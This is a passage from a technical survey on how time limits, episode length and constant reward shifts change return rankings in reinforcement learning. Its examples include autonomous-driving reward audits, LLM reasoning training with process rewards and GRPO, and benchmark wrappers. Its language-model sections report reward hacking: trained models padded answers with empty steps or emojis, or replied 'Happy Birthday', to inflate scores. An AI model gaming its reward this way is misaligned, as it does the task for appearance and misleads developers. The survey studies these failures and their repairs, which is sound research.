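| 100 steps | −100 | −100 | 100% |
| 200 steps | −200 | −100 | Any (even a certain crash beats parking) |

Each extra step before the limit raises the tolerated crash probability by 1.25 percentage points, until it reaches 100%.

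The reversal disappears if both cars run to the limit and the wrecked one keeps receiving −1 per step. The crash then returns −149 at a limit of 50 and −299 at a limit of 200, and the parked car's return is 99 higher in both cases. As in the maze, training has to follow this rule too.

Discounting can remove the reversal as well. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a parked car's return can never fall below $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$. The return is about −39 at 50 steps and −87 at 200, so the reward function passes at both limits. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the returns are about −44 and −127, and the reward function fails again at the 200-step limit.

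A published reward function has much the same structure. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 function for driving through a roundabout gives −0.1 per step, −10 for a collision and −1 for leaving the lane. A car that leaves its lane and crashes on the first step returns about −11, while one that stays parked for the full 50 seconds returns −50. If the episode limit were below about 11 seconds, the parked car would have the higher return.

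### Verdicts that depend on the time limit

In the audit, the car crashes halfway through the trip, after it has collected rewards for driving. Six of the seven failing reward functions give that trip a positive return and never give the parked car more than 0, so they fail at any time limit. Whether the other three reward functions fail depends on the limit.

One of these three is the 2020 function by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde. It gives up to 1 point per step for driving close to a desired speed, and a parked car gets 0.25 per step when the desired speed is 30 km/h. Training had no time limit, but an episode ended if the car stopped for no reason. Knox and colleagues assumed that this rule takes effect after 10 seconds, so a parked car gets a return of 25.

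| Reward function | Limit in the audit | Crash halfway | Parked car | Verdict changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | 20 seconds | −10.1 | −1 | 3.4 minutes |
| LeTS-Drive | 2 minutes | −2,342 | −120 | 39 minutes |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 10 seconds | 599 | 25 | 4 minutes |

(The audit prints −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, which leaves out the penalty for speed. Its reported indifference point fits −2,342.)

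The first two reward functions pass at the time limits used in the audit but would fail at long enough ones. The third fails at its audit limit and would pass if the limit were longer than four minutes, but beyond eight minutes the parked car would also earn more reward than the successful trip.

Isele and colleagues used two time limits, 20 seconds for intersections with a clear view and 60 seconds for those with a blocked one. At 60 seconds, waiting returns −3. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, then under the same reward function, crossing has a higher expected return than waiting up to a crash probability of 35% where the view is blocked, compared with 16.5% where it is clear.

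Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the time limits only make training practical and aren't part of the task. If so, the parked car's return should include rewards after the limit, discounted as in training. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, Isele and colleagues' reward function passes however long the car waits, because the discounted penalties for waiting never total more than 1. Toromanoff and colleagues' function always fails, because the parked car's return is at most 25 and the crash's is about 100. LeTS-Drive trained without discounting and discarded any trajectory that reached the limit, so its agent never learned from the −120 in the table. Without a limit, the parked car's return would keep falling and eventually drop below the crash's.

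Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change whether a reward function passes the audit. In Min, Kim and Huh's 2019 highway task, the car can't drive slower than 40 km/h, so the auditors replaced the parked car with a refusal to drive, which has a return of 0. They estimated returns of 673.9 for the crash, after 675 steps, and 1,357.9 for the successful trip, after 1,350 steps. Subtracting 1 from every step's reward changes these to −1.1 and 7.9, while the refusal to drive has no steps and stays at 0. The crash now scores below the refusal to drive, so the reward function passes the audit with the same crash penalty as before.

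### What three trips can miss

The auditors had to assume many details of other people's environments, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave no length and ideal driving up to the crash. They expect the overall result to hold under other assumptions, which they invite readers to try. It probably does hold for the six reward functions that fail at any time limit.

The result also depends on which trips are compared. The CARLA reward function fails because the reward for half a trip is far larger than the penalty for the crash. If the car left its lane and crashed within the first metre, its return would be below 0 and the function would pass. A function that passes may also still reward bad trips that nobody tried, such as driving in circles to collect reward for progress. For a policy that already behaves badly, Knox and colleagues suggest taking one of its trajectories, editing out the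 bad behaviour and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function has a loophole.

These trips also can't reveal what a reward function leaves out. In the journal version of the audit, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), the researchers judge that all ten functions omit at least one thing that matters in driving, such as fuel, passenger comfort or obeying the law.

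### Scoring a whole ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from the first section extends the audit from a few pairs to a whole ranking. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example with returns of 10 for success, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash. The example also includes a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an expected return of 4. People would probably rank the parked car above the gamble, but the reward function ranks the gamble higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

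This disagreement also comes from the indifference point. Under this reward function, a gamble is worth taking if it crashes in fewer than one trip in six, and this one crashes in one trip in ten. If it crashed in one trip in five, its expected return would be −2, all six pairs would agree, and the coefficient would be 1, even though the same reward function would still permit far too many crashes.

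The coefficient does not correct for unequal lengths, so the time limit affects it just as it affects the audit. In the example with −1 per step and −100 for a crash, people would rank success first, then the parked car, then the crash. The coefficient is 1 at a limit of 50 steps and 0.33 at a limit of 200.

Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 experiments couldn't reveal this because their test environment cuts every episode off at 200 steps. In that setting, the coefficient helped eleven practitioners choose the better of two reward functions 93% of the time, up from 65% without it.

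Unequal episode lengths can also help, because ranking the episodes can reveal a badly chosen per-step constant in the reward. If people consistently prefer the quicker of two otherwise similar trips, a reward function that gives a positive reward for every extra step will match their rankings poorly.

It is unclear how many trajectories the coefficient needs. In the 2025 environment, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and using 100 trajectories raised this to 0.98. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how well the coefficient predicts which trained racing agents the source of the preferences will favour, and found it reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The full set had 400 preferences, but the paper's main experiments each collected at most 40, so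 the coefficient probably contributed little to them.

### Training on the coefficient

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues turned the coefficient into a training objective called Soft-TAC. For each pair of trajectories, let $y$ be 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. Training maximises the average of

$$y\,\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to the gap in returns. The function flattens out for large gaps, so a pair that the model ranks badly wrong has almost no influence on training. This protects the model from mislabelled pairs. But if one trajectory is much longer than the other, its length alone could create such a gap, and training might then ignore a correct label.

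Their Hopper experiment used thousands of pairs derived from human ratings. Agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards had an average return of 1,011 under the environment's own reward, compared with 991 for agents trained on rewards learned with the standard logistic loss and 2,540 for agents trained on the environment's reward itself. The averages don't show how the agents moved, but 1,011 and 991 are close to what a Hopper gets for standing still.

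The researchers also taught fast driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using 1,429 pairs in which the shorter lap time counted as better. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed. Progress over a complete lap adds up to the same total however long the lap takes, so if each recording covers one lap, this term can't distinguish fast laps from slow ones without discounting. Soft-TAC raised the weight to 7 from its default of 1, and the agents' average lap time fell from 276 to 271 seconds. The standard loss lowered the weight to 0.5, and its agents averaged 278 seconds.

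## Language models: answers of different lengths

Training a language model involves comparing returns for answers of different lengths, much as the driving audit compared returns for trips of different durations. Here the model itself controls how long each episode lasts, because it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can stop at any point. Developers can score the answer as a whole or add up scores for each reasoning step. With the second method, the return depends on the number of steps.

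### One score or a sum of scores

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a language model's answer as an episode. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode terminates when the model produces an end token, and is truncated if the model uses up its token budget first.

If a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, a correct answer of 200 tokens has the same return as one of 20,000. Developers can't tell from this reward where a wrong answer went wrong, so some train a process reward model, a second network that scores each reasoning step. If the return is the sum of the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ of an answer with $K$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to every score changes the return by $cK$, which can again change how answers of different lengths rank.

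Suppose one answer is a sound solution with six steps that score 0.9 each. A second answer adds 40 useless steps, which score 0.15 each, to the end of the same solution. A third stops after one good step without solving the problem.

| Reward | Six-step solution | Solution and 40 useless steps | One step, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of step scores | 5.4 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
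| Sum after subtracting 1 from every score | −0.6 | −34.6 | −0.1 |

With positive scores, the padded answer has the highest return of the three, even though the process reward model gave the padding low scores. With negative scores, giving up after one step has the highest return. Both sets of scores rank individual steps in the same order.

### Empty steps worth more than a correct answer

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the effect of positive step scores when training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus 5 for a correct final answer. The model learned to write many short steps with no content, and eventually each step was a single word or an emoji. One answer, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, included the steps "Step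 ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. Its return was 146.42. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps earn more than the 5 for a correct answer.

On MATH, a benchmark of difficult school mathematics, the model's accuracy was 24.9% before training. Training on correctness alone raised it to 30.6%, but adding the summed step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions. Process reward models are usually good at picking the best of several finished answers, but the answers in such tests rarely contain a hundred empty steps.

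Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is clipping, which subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0) .$$

Every step score is then zero or negative, so an extra step can never raise the return. But this creates a termination bias, an incentive to stop early. If a solution needs ten steps and each falls 0.2 short of the threshold, the attempt loses 2 points. With 5 points for a correct answer, its expected return is positive only if the chance of success is above 40%.

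The other repair, which they call Delta, uses differences between successive scores:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K . \end{cases}$$

The differences cancel in pairs, much as they do in potential shaping, so the first step's score is the only score left in the total. From any later step $k$ before the last, the remaining return is $r_k$ plus the reward for correctness. A step therefore gets credit for its own score but not for the scores of later steps, however many there are.

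Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differences and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% with correctness alone. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Across six models, accuracy with both repairs was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points higher than with correctness alone in five cases and 0.4 points lower in the sixth.

Gao and colleagues also tested two older remedies on answers padded by repeating the last sentence. One divides each score by the number of steps, and the other subtracts a penalty for each step. With enough repetitions, both still gave the padded answer a higher return than the correct solution. Division turns the sum into an average, which rises if the repeated sentence scores better than the rest. A constant penalty works only if it is larger than the repeated sentence's score.

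### Using the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model that can give negative scores to wrong steps. In one of their examples, an answer has three planning steps, which score well, followed by six calculation steps, several of them wrong. The planning steps add up to 2.71 and the whole answer to 2.54, so the language model would have scored higher by stopping after the planning. Language models trained on such sums learned to plan without solving the problem.

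Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. The return from step $t$ of an $n$-step answer is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{up to and including the worst step} \\ 0 & \text{after it.} \end{cases}$$

In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight and then adds the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

With a small $T$ (0.1 in the paper), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The sum can no longer grow with the number of steps.

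The three answers from the earlier example have the following returns under each repair, without the reward for correctness:

| Repair | Six-step solution | Solution and 40 useless steps | One step, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.9 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Differences | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

Cheng and colleagues tested the minimum on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

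| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% |
| Correctness only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus correctness on a tenth of the questions | 53.3% |

Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, while training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Runs that used the minimum also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps as runs that used correctness alone. These results are strong evidence against using the sum, but the 53.3% figure is less certain. Of its five-point lead over correctness alone, 4.5 points come from AMC23, a benchmark with 40 questions. The combination also led on two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. The baselines don't include clipping or differences, so it is unclear which fix works best.

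With the minimum, one good step with no answer scores as well as a full solution, as the table shows. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, accuracy fell sharply at about step 270 while the reward kept rising. The model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model's input is only the text so far, so its scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. Checking correctness on a tenth of the questions solved this problem.

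A constant shift also caused a problem in one variant of PURE. The variant subtracted the average step score of the other answers to the same question from each step's score. Answers with more steps lost more, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. The fix was to calculate the average per token and divide by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

Rewarding only correctness doesn't prevent padding either, because a correct answer gets the same reward with or without repetition. In a run with doubled step scores, long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct appeared at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates.

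### Dividing the loss by answer length

Length can also affect training through the algorithm, even when the reward function ignores it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of $G$ answers to each question. It compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)} .$$

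Adding a constant to each answer's reward doesn't change $A_i$. A reward of 1 or 0 gives the same result as a reward of 1 or −1. Adding a constant for every token does change $A_i$, because the answers have different lengths.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same $A_i$, then averages over the answer's tokens. If we leave out the limits on the size of each update, training follows the gradient of the group's average of

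$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\log \pi(o_i),$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $\pi(o_i)$ is the probability that the model writes the whole answer.

Liu and colleagues object to the factor $1/|o_i|$. Suppose two wrong answers both have $A_i = -1$. The weight on each token is −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the factor makes the push against the longer answer ten times weaker. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones.

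Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the token budget, instead of the answer's length, and does not divide by the standard deviation. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers at first grew longer with both algorithms. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off, while wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, which other researchers had taken as a sign of emerging reasoning ability.

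They also examined five open-source programs for PPO. All five divided by answer length, although PPO's published formula does not. Two teams can therefore use the same reward function and name the same algorithm, but train in ways that favor different answer lengths.

#### Conflicting results on length

There is better evidence that the division affects length than that removing it improves accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones, as the formula predicts. But in *VL Norm* (2025), which covers mathematics problems and a number puzzle called CountDown, GRPO's division gave the highest average score, 0.680, and Dr. GRPO's constant gave the lowest, 0.662. Nearly all of the gap comes from CountDown, since the two differed by at most 0.007 on the mathematics problems. *Dissecting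 Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated a comparison between training on correct and on incorrect answers without the length bias, and found the same trends in performance.

The division may not be the only cause of longer answers. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) points out that answers also grow on questions so easy that the model always gets them right. The answers to such a question all get the same reward, so $A_i$ is 0 and the question contributes nothing to training. The paper attributes the growth to hard questions, from which the model learns to write words such as "wait" and "however", which it then also uses on easy questions. This doesn't rule out the length bias, since a tendency to write longer wrong answers on hard questions could spread in the same way.

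Answers can also shrink under GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO drove answer length almost to zero, while rewarding the reasoning process without a length penalty made answers grow until training became unstable. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues found that answers to coding problems grew longer in Qwen 3 models but stayed stable or became shorter in the older Qwen 2.5. A change in answer length is therefore weak evidence about the reward function unless the model, task and normalisation are the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO if answers get longer while accuracy doesn't improve, which seems reasonable given these mixed results.

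#### A penalty for each token

Some reward functions penalise length on purpose. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) discusses a common form, in which a correct answer of $|o|$ tokens gets $1 - \lambda|o|$ and a wrong one gets 0. The penalty is a constant negative reward per token, but it applies only to correct answers. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens scores below a wrong one.

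A smaller penalty can also have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers with 1,000 and 1,100 tokens. Their rewards are 0.90 and 0.89, but their $A_i$ values are +1 and −1, the same as for a correct and a wrong answer. The paper reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

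*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) lets the sign of the length term vary between questions. The method sorts a group of answers by length and compares the accuracy of the longer half with that of the shorter half. If three of the four longest answers are correct but only one of the four shortest, the reward favors longer answers for that question. If the shorter half does better, the reward favors shorter answers, and if there is no clear difference, it ignores length. With groups this small, the sign will sometimes be wrong by chance.

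### Answers that reach the token cap

When a walking robot reaches its time limit, the algorithm can bootstrap from the estimated value of the last state. GRPO doesn't estimate values, so developers have to decide how to score an answer that the token cap cuts off. If they count it as wrong, sound reasoning can get the same penalty as a mistake.

Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, tried two alternatives. Overlong filtering leaves truncated answers out of the loss. Soft overlong punishment adds a penalty that grows near the cap. With their settings, it is

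$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |o| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |o| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |o| > 20{,}480 . \end{cases}$$

Before the penalty, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. The penalty for an answer with 18,432 tokens is 0.5, so a correct answer of that length gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets −1.5.

Overlong filtering during training raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. Soft punishment later raised it from 38% to 41%, and a loss that gives every token in a group equal weight raised it to 42%. The changes were added one after another, so each gain may depend on the changes before it.

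*VL Norm* reports that, by contrast, neither filtering nor soft punishment helped a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown. Filtering produced the longest answers and soft punishment the shortest. CountDown may need less reasoning than AIME, so that fewer good answers reach the cap, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

The formula for $A_i$ helps explain why filtering leads to long answers. Leaving out a truncated answer has the same effect as setting its $A_i$ to 0, the value for an average answer in the group. If a fifth of the answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, a truncated answer in effect scores 0.2 and a wrong one scores 0. Training then favors writing until the cap over finishing with a wrong answer.

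Li and colleagues found this trade-off in coding models. Leaving out every truncated answer made answers grow faster and accuracy peak early and then decline. Their alternative leaves out an answer, by setting $A_i$ to 0, only if it reaches the cap, isn't known to be wrong and doesn't end in repetition (its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them), and then only with probability $\rho$. This was more stable and ended with higher accuracy than leaving out all truncated answers or none. Lower values of $\rho$ gave slower progress but a higher peak.

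Other developers count overlong answers as wrong because they want short ones. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to correct answers no longer than a threshold and 0 to all others. According to the paper, this rule can match the best known trade-offs between accuracy and length. Models adapt to a length limit during training. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the answers hit the limit at the start of training, and fewer did later.

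These results conflict less if we distinguish two purposes of the cap, as with time limits for robots. If users want answers under 4,000 tokens, an overlong answer has failed and a score of 0 is correct. If the cap only saves computing time during training, a model given a score of 0 learns to avoid reasoning that would be useful later. A comparison of two reward functions should use the same cap and scoring rule for both. Otherwise, the one that encourages longer answers may lose only because more of its answers were cut off.

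### Turn limits for agents

A language model can also act as an agent that works in turns, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The episode usually has a maximum number of turns, and developers again disagree about what an agent should receive when it runs out:

| Rule at the turn limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Reward of 0, as for failure | Running out is no worse than a wrong answer |
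| Reward of −1 | Even a poor guess is better than running out |
| No contribution to training | Running out counts as an average result |

*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives a reward of −1 to agents that never submit an answer. *Video-o3* (2026) leaves out attempts that exceed the limit on turns or text, to avoid penalising long searches. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for success with a linear penalty that starts once the agent passes a set number of turns. The maximum number of turns doubles in the second stage of training, so an attempt that would have run out of turns in the first stage can still succeed.

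A fixed number of turns avoids the choice. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to improve GPU code over $n$ turns, and each turn's reward is the discounted sum of its own score and the later ones. Because every attempt has the same number of turns, adding a constant to the reward is harmless. This works because the agent can always try to improve the code further, and it would work less well for a task with a clear finish.

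The turn limit can also reverse a comparison after training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B with different turn limits, before and after GRPO training. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts. FrozenLake is a grid puzzle with a full limit of 70 turns, and DeepCoder-MT is a coding task with a full limit of 10.

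| Model | FrozenLake, 25% of turns | FrozenLake, all turns | DeepCoder-MT, 25% of turns | DeepCoder-MT, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| GRPO, full limit | 28.7 | 72.4 | 29.2 | 59.0 |
| GRPO, varied limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 38.1 | 61.2 |

GRPO training at the full turn limit clearly helped when all turns were available, but the untrained model did better on both tasks when only a quarter of the turns were allowed. This reversal also depends on the algorithm. On FrozenLake, a model trained with PPO scored 38.5 at the short limit, compared with 30.3 for the untrained model.

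The reward for success isn't discounted, so an agent trained at the full turn limit earns no more by finishing sooner. Zhu and colleagues found that training at the full limit mainly improved recovery from mistakes. In FrozenLake, the trained model chose the better next action in 65.7% of cases after they inserted a wrong move, but in only 42.8% of ordinary situations. Recovering from a mistake takes extra turns, which a short limit doesn't allow.

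Their remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the reward function but draws a different turn limit for each task during training, from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt gives the agent its total and remaining turns, much as the time-aware Hopper agents received the time left. An attempt that runs out of turns gets a reward of 0. Across four tasks and three algorithms, BudgetMix raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the full number of turns, and by about 1 point when they had all of them.

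The rollout method has the same problem when researchers use it to compare reward functions for agents. If one function leads to careful first moves and another to good recovery from mistakes, the first may perform better at 10 turns and the second at 70. Testing both at several turn limits would reveal this, provided the agents know how many turns they have.

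## Giving benchmark environments a common horizon

In a simulated robot task or a game, researchers can run every episode for the same number of steps. They then have to decide what happens in the steps after a fall or a success. For a Hopper that falls early, that decision can change the return by a factor of five.

### What the imitation library blocks

The imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or Christiano and colleagues' preference method on episodes of varying length. All three learn a reward and train an agent on it. If the end of an episode carries information about the task, the agent can perform well even when the learned reward captures little of that task. In CartPole, for example, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a constant positive reward is enough to teach the agent to balance it. The library exempts behavioural cloning and DAgger,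 a method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in the states the learner has reached. Both learn from individual transitions, so they can't exploit the length of an episode.

The exemption applies only to training. Suppose researchers train one Hopper policy by cloning and another with GAIL, both under the usual fall rule, and score them by return. The rule affects what GAIL learns but not what the cloned policy learns, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the two methods.

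A user can override the check by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The documentation lists three acceptable reasons: studying the bias itself, testing that the code still runs on variable-horizon tasks, and working on a task where the ending is trivial but the behaviour to learn is complex. For example, a robot might have to solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if it falls over. In that third case, researchers should disclose the ending prominently. Hopper would hardly qualify, since an agent can reach a third of the expert's return just by staying up. The developers also decline to tune their algorithms for variable-length episodes, "as it would not represent real progress".

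For evaluation they recommend a sister project, seals, the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications. It contains small diagnostic tasks and "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks. The renovated versions remove side channels such as episode boundaries and add to the observation whatever an algorithm needs to calculate the reward. The renovation is incomplete for Atari. According to the package page, which labels the software an early beta, most of the fixed-length Atari games still show the score on screen, though a separate tool can cover it.

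### Three ways to fill the remaining steps

#### Wait in an absorbing state

The seals source code includes a wrapper, `AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper`, that adds an absorbing state to an existing environment. A user can apply it as follows.

1. Build the environment without its default time limit, because the wrapper would mistake a timeout for an ending. A helper function in seals does this.
2. Add the wrapper. When the environment reports an end, the wrapper passes on that step's observation and reward but reports that the episode continues.
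3. From the next step on, the wrapper ignores the agent's actions and returns a fixed observation and a fixed reward. By default, the reward is 0 and the observation is the last real one, repeated.
4. Put a time limit around the result, because the wrapper itself never ends an episode. The `TimeLimit` wrapper in Gymnasium marks the end as a truncation.

The *Utilities* reference page for seals suggests this wrapper for tasks like MountainCar, where the episode ends in success and there is nothing left to simulate.

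#### Let the physics run on

An environment can keep simulating a robot after it falls. In Gymnasium, setting `terminate_when_unhealthy=False` stops Hopper episodes from ending at a fall. It also turns off the check for extreme positions and velocities, so an episode can reach the time limit even if the simulation has become unstable.

Whether a fallen Hopper keeps collecting its health bonus of 1 depends on the version. *Mujoco* (2020), a set of notes on these simulators, reproduces code for an early Walker2D that adds 1 unconditionally on every step. Versions up to 2 have no setting for the fall rule, so a user has to ignore the "done" flag to keep stepping after a fall, and an unconditional bonus then continues. Version 3 of Hopper gives the bonus if the robot is healthy or if the fall rule is on.

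| Hopper version | Bonus with the fall rule on | Bonus after a fall, with the rule off or ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Every step | Continues |
| 3 and 4 | Every step, including the fall | Stops |
| 5 | Only while healthy | Stops |

The entry for version 4 assumes that its developers kept the condition when they moved the environments to a newer simulator. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that before version 5 the bonus was given on every step, whether or not the agent was healthy. That description fits the default setting, but apparently not version 3 with the fall rule off.

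Benchmark scores support this reading. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested the algorithms in their *imitation* library on seals environments, including a version 3 Hopper in which the episode does not end when the robot falls. A random policy averaged a return of −60 on this Hopper. An unconditional bonus would have added 1,000 over a full episode, so the robot would have had to travel more than 8 metres backwards to score −60.

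The same benchmark shows how the algorithms perform once falls no longer end the episode. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

| Policy | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −60 | −22 | −356 |
| Expert | 2,631 | 2,673 | 2,408 |
| GAIL | 2,671 | 2,643 | 2,126 |
| AIRL | 2,675 | 722 | −110 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,243 | 2,512 | 1,953 |
| DAgger | 442 | 2,669 | 2,321 |

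With fixed-length episodes, AIRL matched the expert on Hopper. In Wang and Li's experiments, where falls ended the episode, agents trained on the same reward formula scored 0 on that task. Part of the difference is probably that an agent can't avoid negative rewards by falling early when the length is fixed, although the two studies also used different code and settings. Episode length can't be the only problem, since AIRL still did badly on Walker and Ant.

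#### Reset and continue

The `AutoResetWrapper` in the seals library hides the end of each run and resets the environment, much as Christiano and colleagues did in their Atari games. An outer time limit again sets the episode length. By default, the wrapper discards the last observation of the old run and returns the first observation of the new one. In an alternative mode, it returns the last observation and then takes one extra step to reset, with a reward of 0.

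Gymnasium has a similar tool, `Autoreset`, called `AutoResetWrapper` before version 1.0. It also restarts the environment, but it still reports each termination and truncation to the algorithm, so someone who uses it by mistake leaves the episode endings visible. Until version 1.5, Gymnasium's recorder of episode returns and lengths could carry totals over from one episode to the next in environments that reset automatically, so older logs need checking.

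### A fall at step 200

Suppose a Hopper earns a reward of 3 per step, 1 from the health bonus and 2 from moving at 2 metres per second. It falls at step 200, and the episode limit is 1,000 steps. The table compares it with a Hopper that stands still and one that runs at the same speed without falling. Returns are undiscounted and leave out the small penalty for effort.

| After a fall | Falls at step 200 | Stands still | Never falls |
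|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Absorbing state with a reward of 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Physics runs on, bonus stops | About 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Physics runs on, bonus continues | 1,400 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reset, and another fall every 200 steps | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the bonus continues after a fall, a robot that lies on the ground for 800 steps still scores higher than one that stays upright throughout. A researcher who upgrades from a patched version 2 to version 5 could see the ranking of these two policies reverse without changing the reward formula.

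The absorbing state gives the same returns as ending the episode, so a constant shift that applies only to real steps can still change the ranking, as in the maze. Subtracting 4 from the reward for each real step gives the Hopper that falls a return of −200 and the one that never falls −1,000. If the absorbing state gives −4 per step, the returns are −3,400 and −1,000, which restores the original order. Users of the seals wrapper therefore have to change its `absorb_reward` argument whenever they shift the reward.

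Resetting makes the constant harmless without any such adjustment, because the agent earns ordinary rewards on every step. However, falls don't reduce the return in the example, or reduce it only from 3,000 to 2,988 with the extra reset step. A Hopper that never falls but runs a little more slowly, earning 2.5 per step, would therefore score below one that falls every 200 steps. A penalty of more than 100 per reset would reverse that order.

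*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found this kind of behaviour in trained agents. It compared policies that learn from rewards across resets with policies that count rewards only up to the next reset. The paper attributes additional resets to a small reset penalty, which is outweighed by the extra reward from aggressive actions. With a larger penalty, agents caused fewer resets in most cases, and their average reward per step usually stayed about the same, though it rose in a few cases. However, the penalty is then part of the reward function, and someone has to choose its size.

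### What a learned reward gives after the end

The table above uses the environment's own reward. If the program also applies a learned reward to the extra steps, a constant added to that reward cancels when returns are compared, but the network's output on those steps may mean very little.

Repeating the last observation can make a fallen robot appear to be moving. Suppose Hopper was moving forward at 2 metres per second when it crossed the height limit. The observation includes velocities, so every repeated copy records that speed. A network that has learned to reward forward velocity might give about 3 on each of the 800 remaining steps, for an episode return of about 3,000, as if Hopper had never fallen. A network that calculates speed from the change in position would get a speed of zero on those steps.

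A special observation, such as a row of zeros, avoids that problem but is unlike anything in the training data. If the network happens to output 0.5 for it, 800 steps add 400 to the return, while an output of −0.5 would subtract 400. Zeros also aren't always neutral. In PointMass, where the goal is the middle of a line, they would presumably describe a point at rest on the goal.

The wrapper also ignores the agent's actions, but a learned reward may still depend on them. An agent could then raise its return by choosing the torque with the highest learned reward, even though the torque no longer moves anything.

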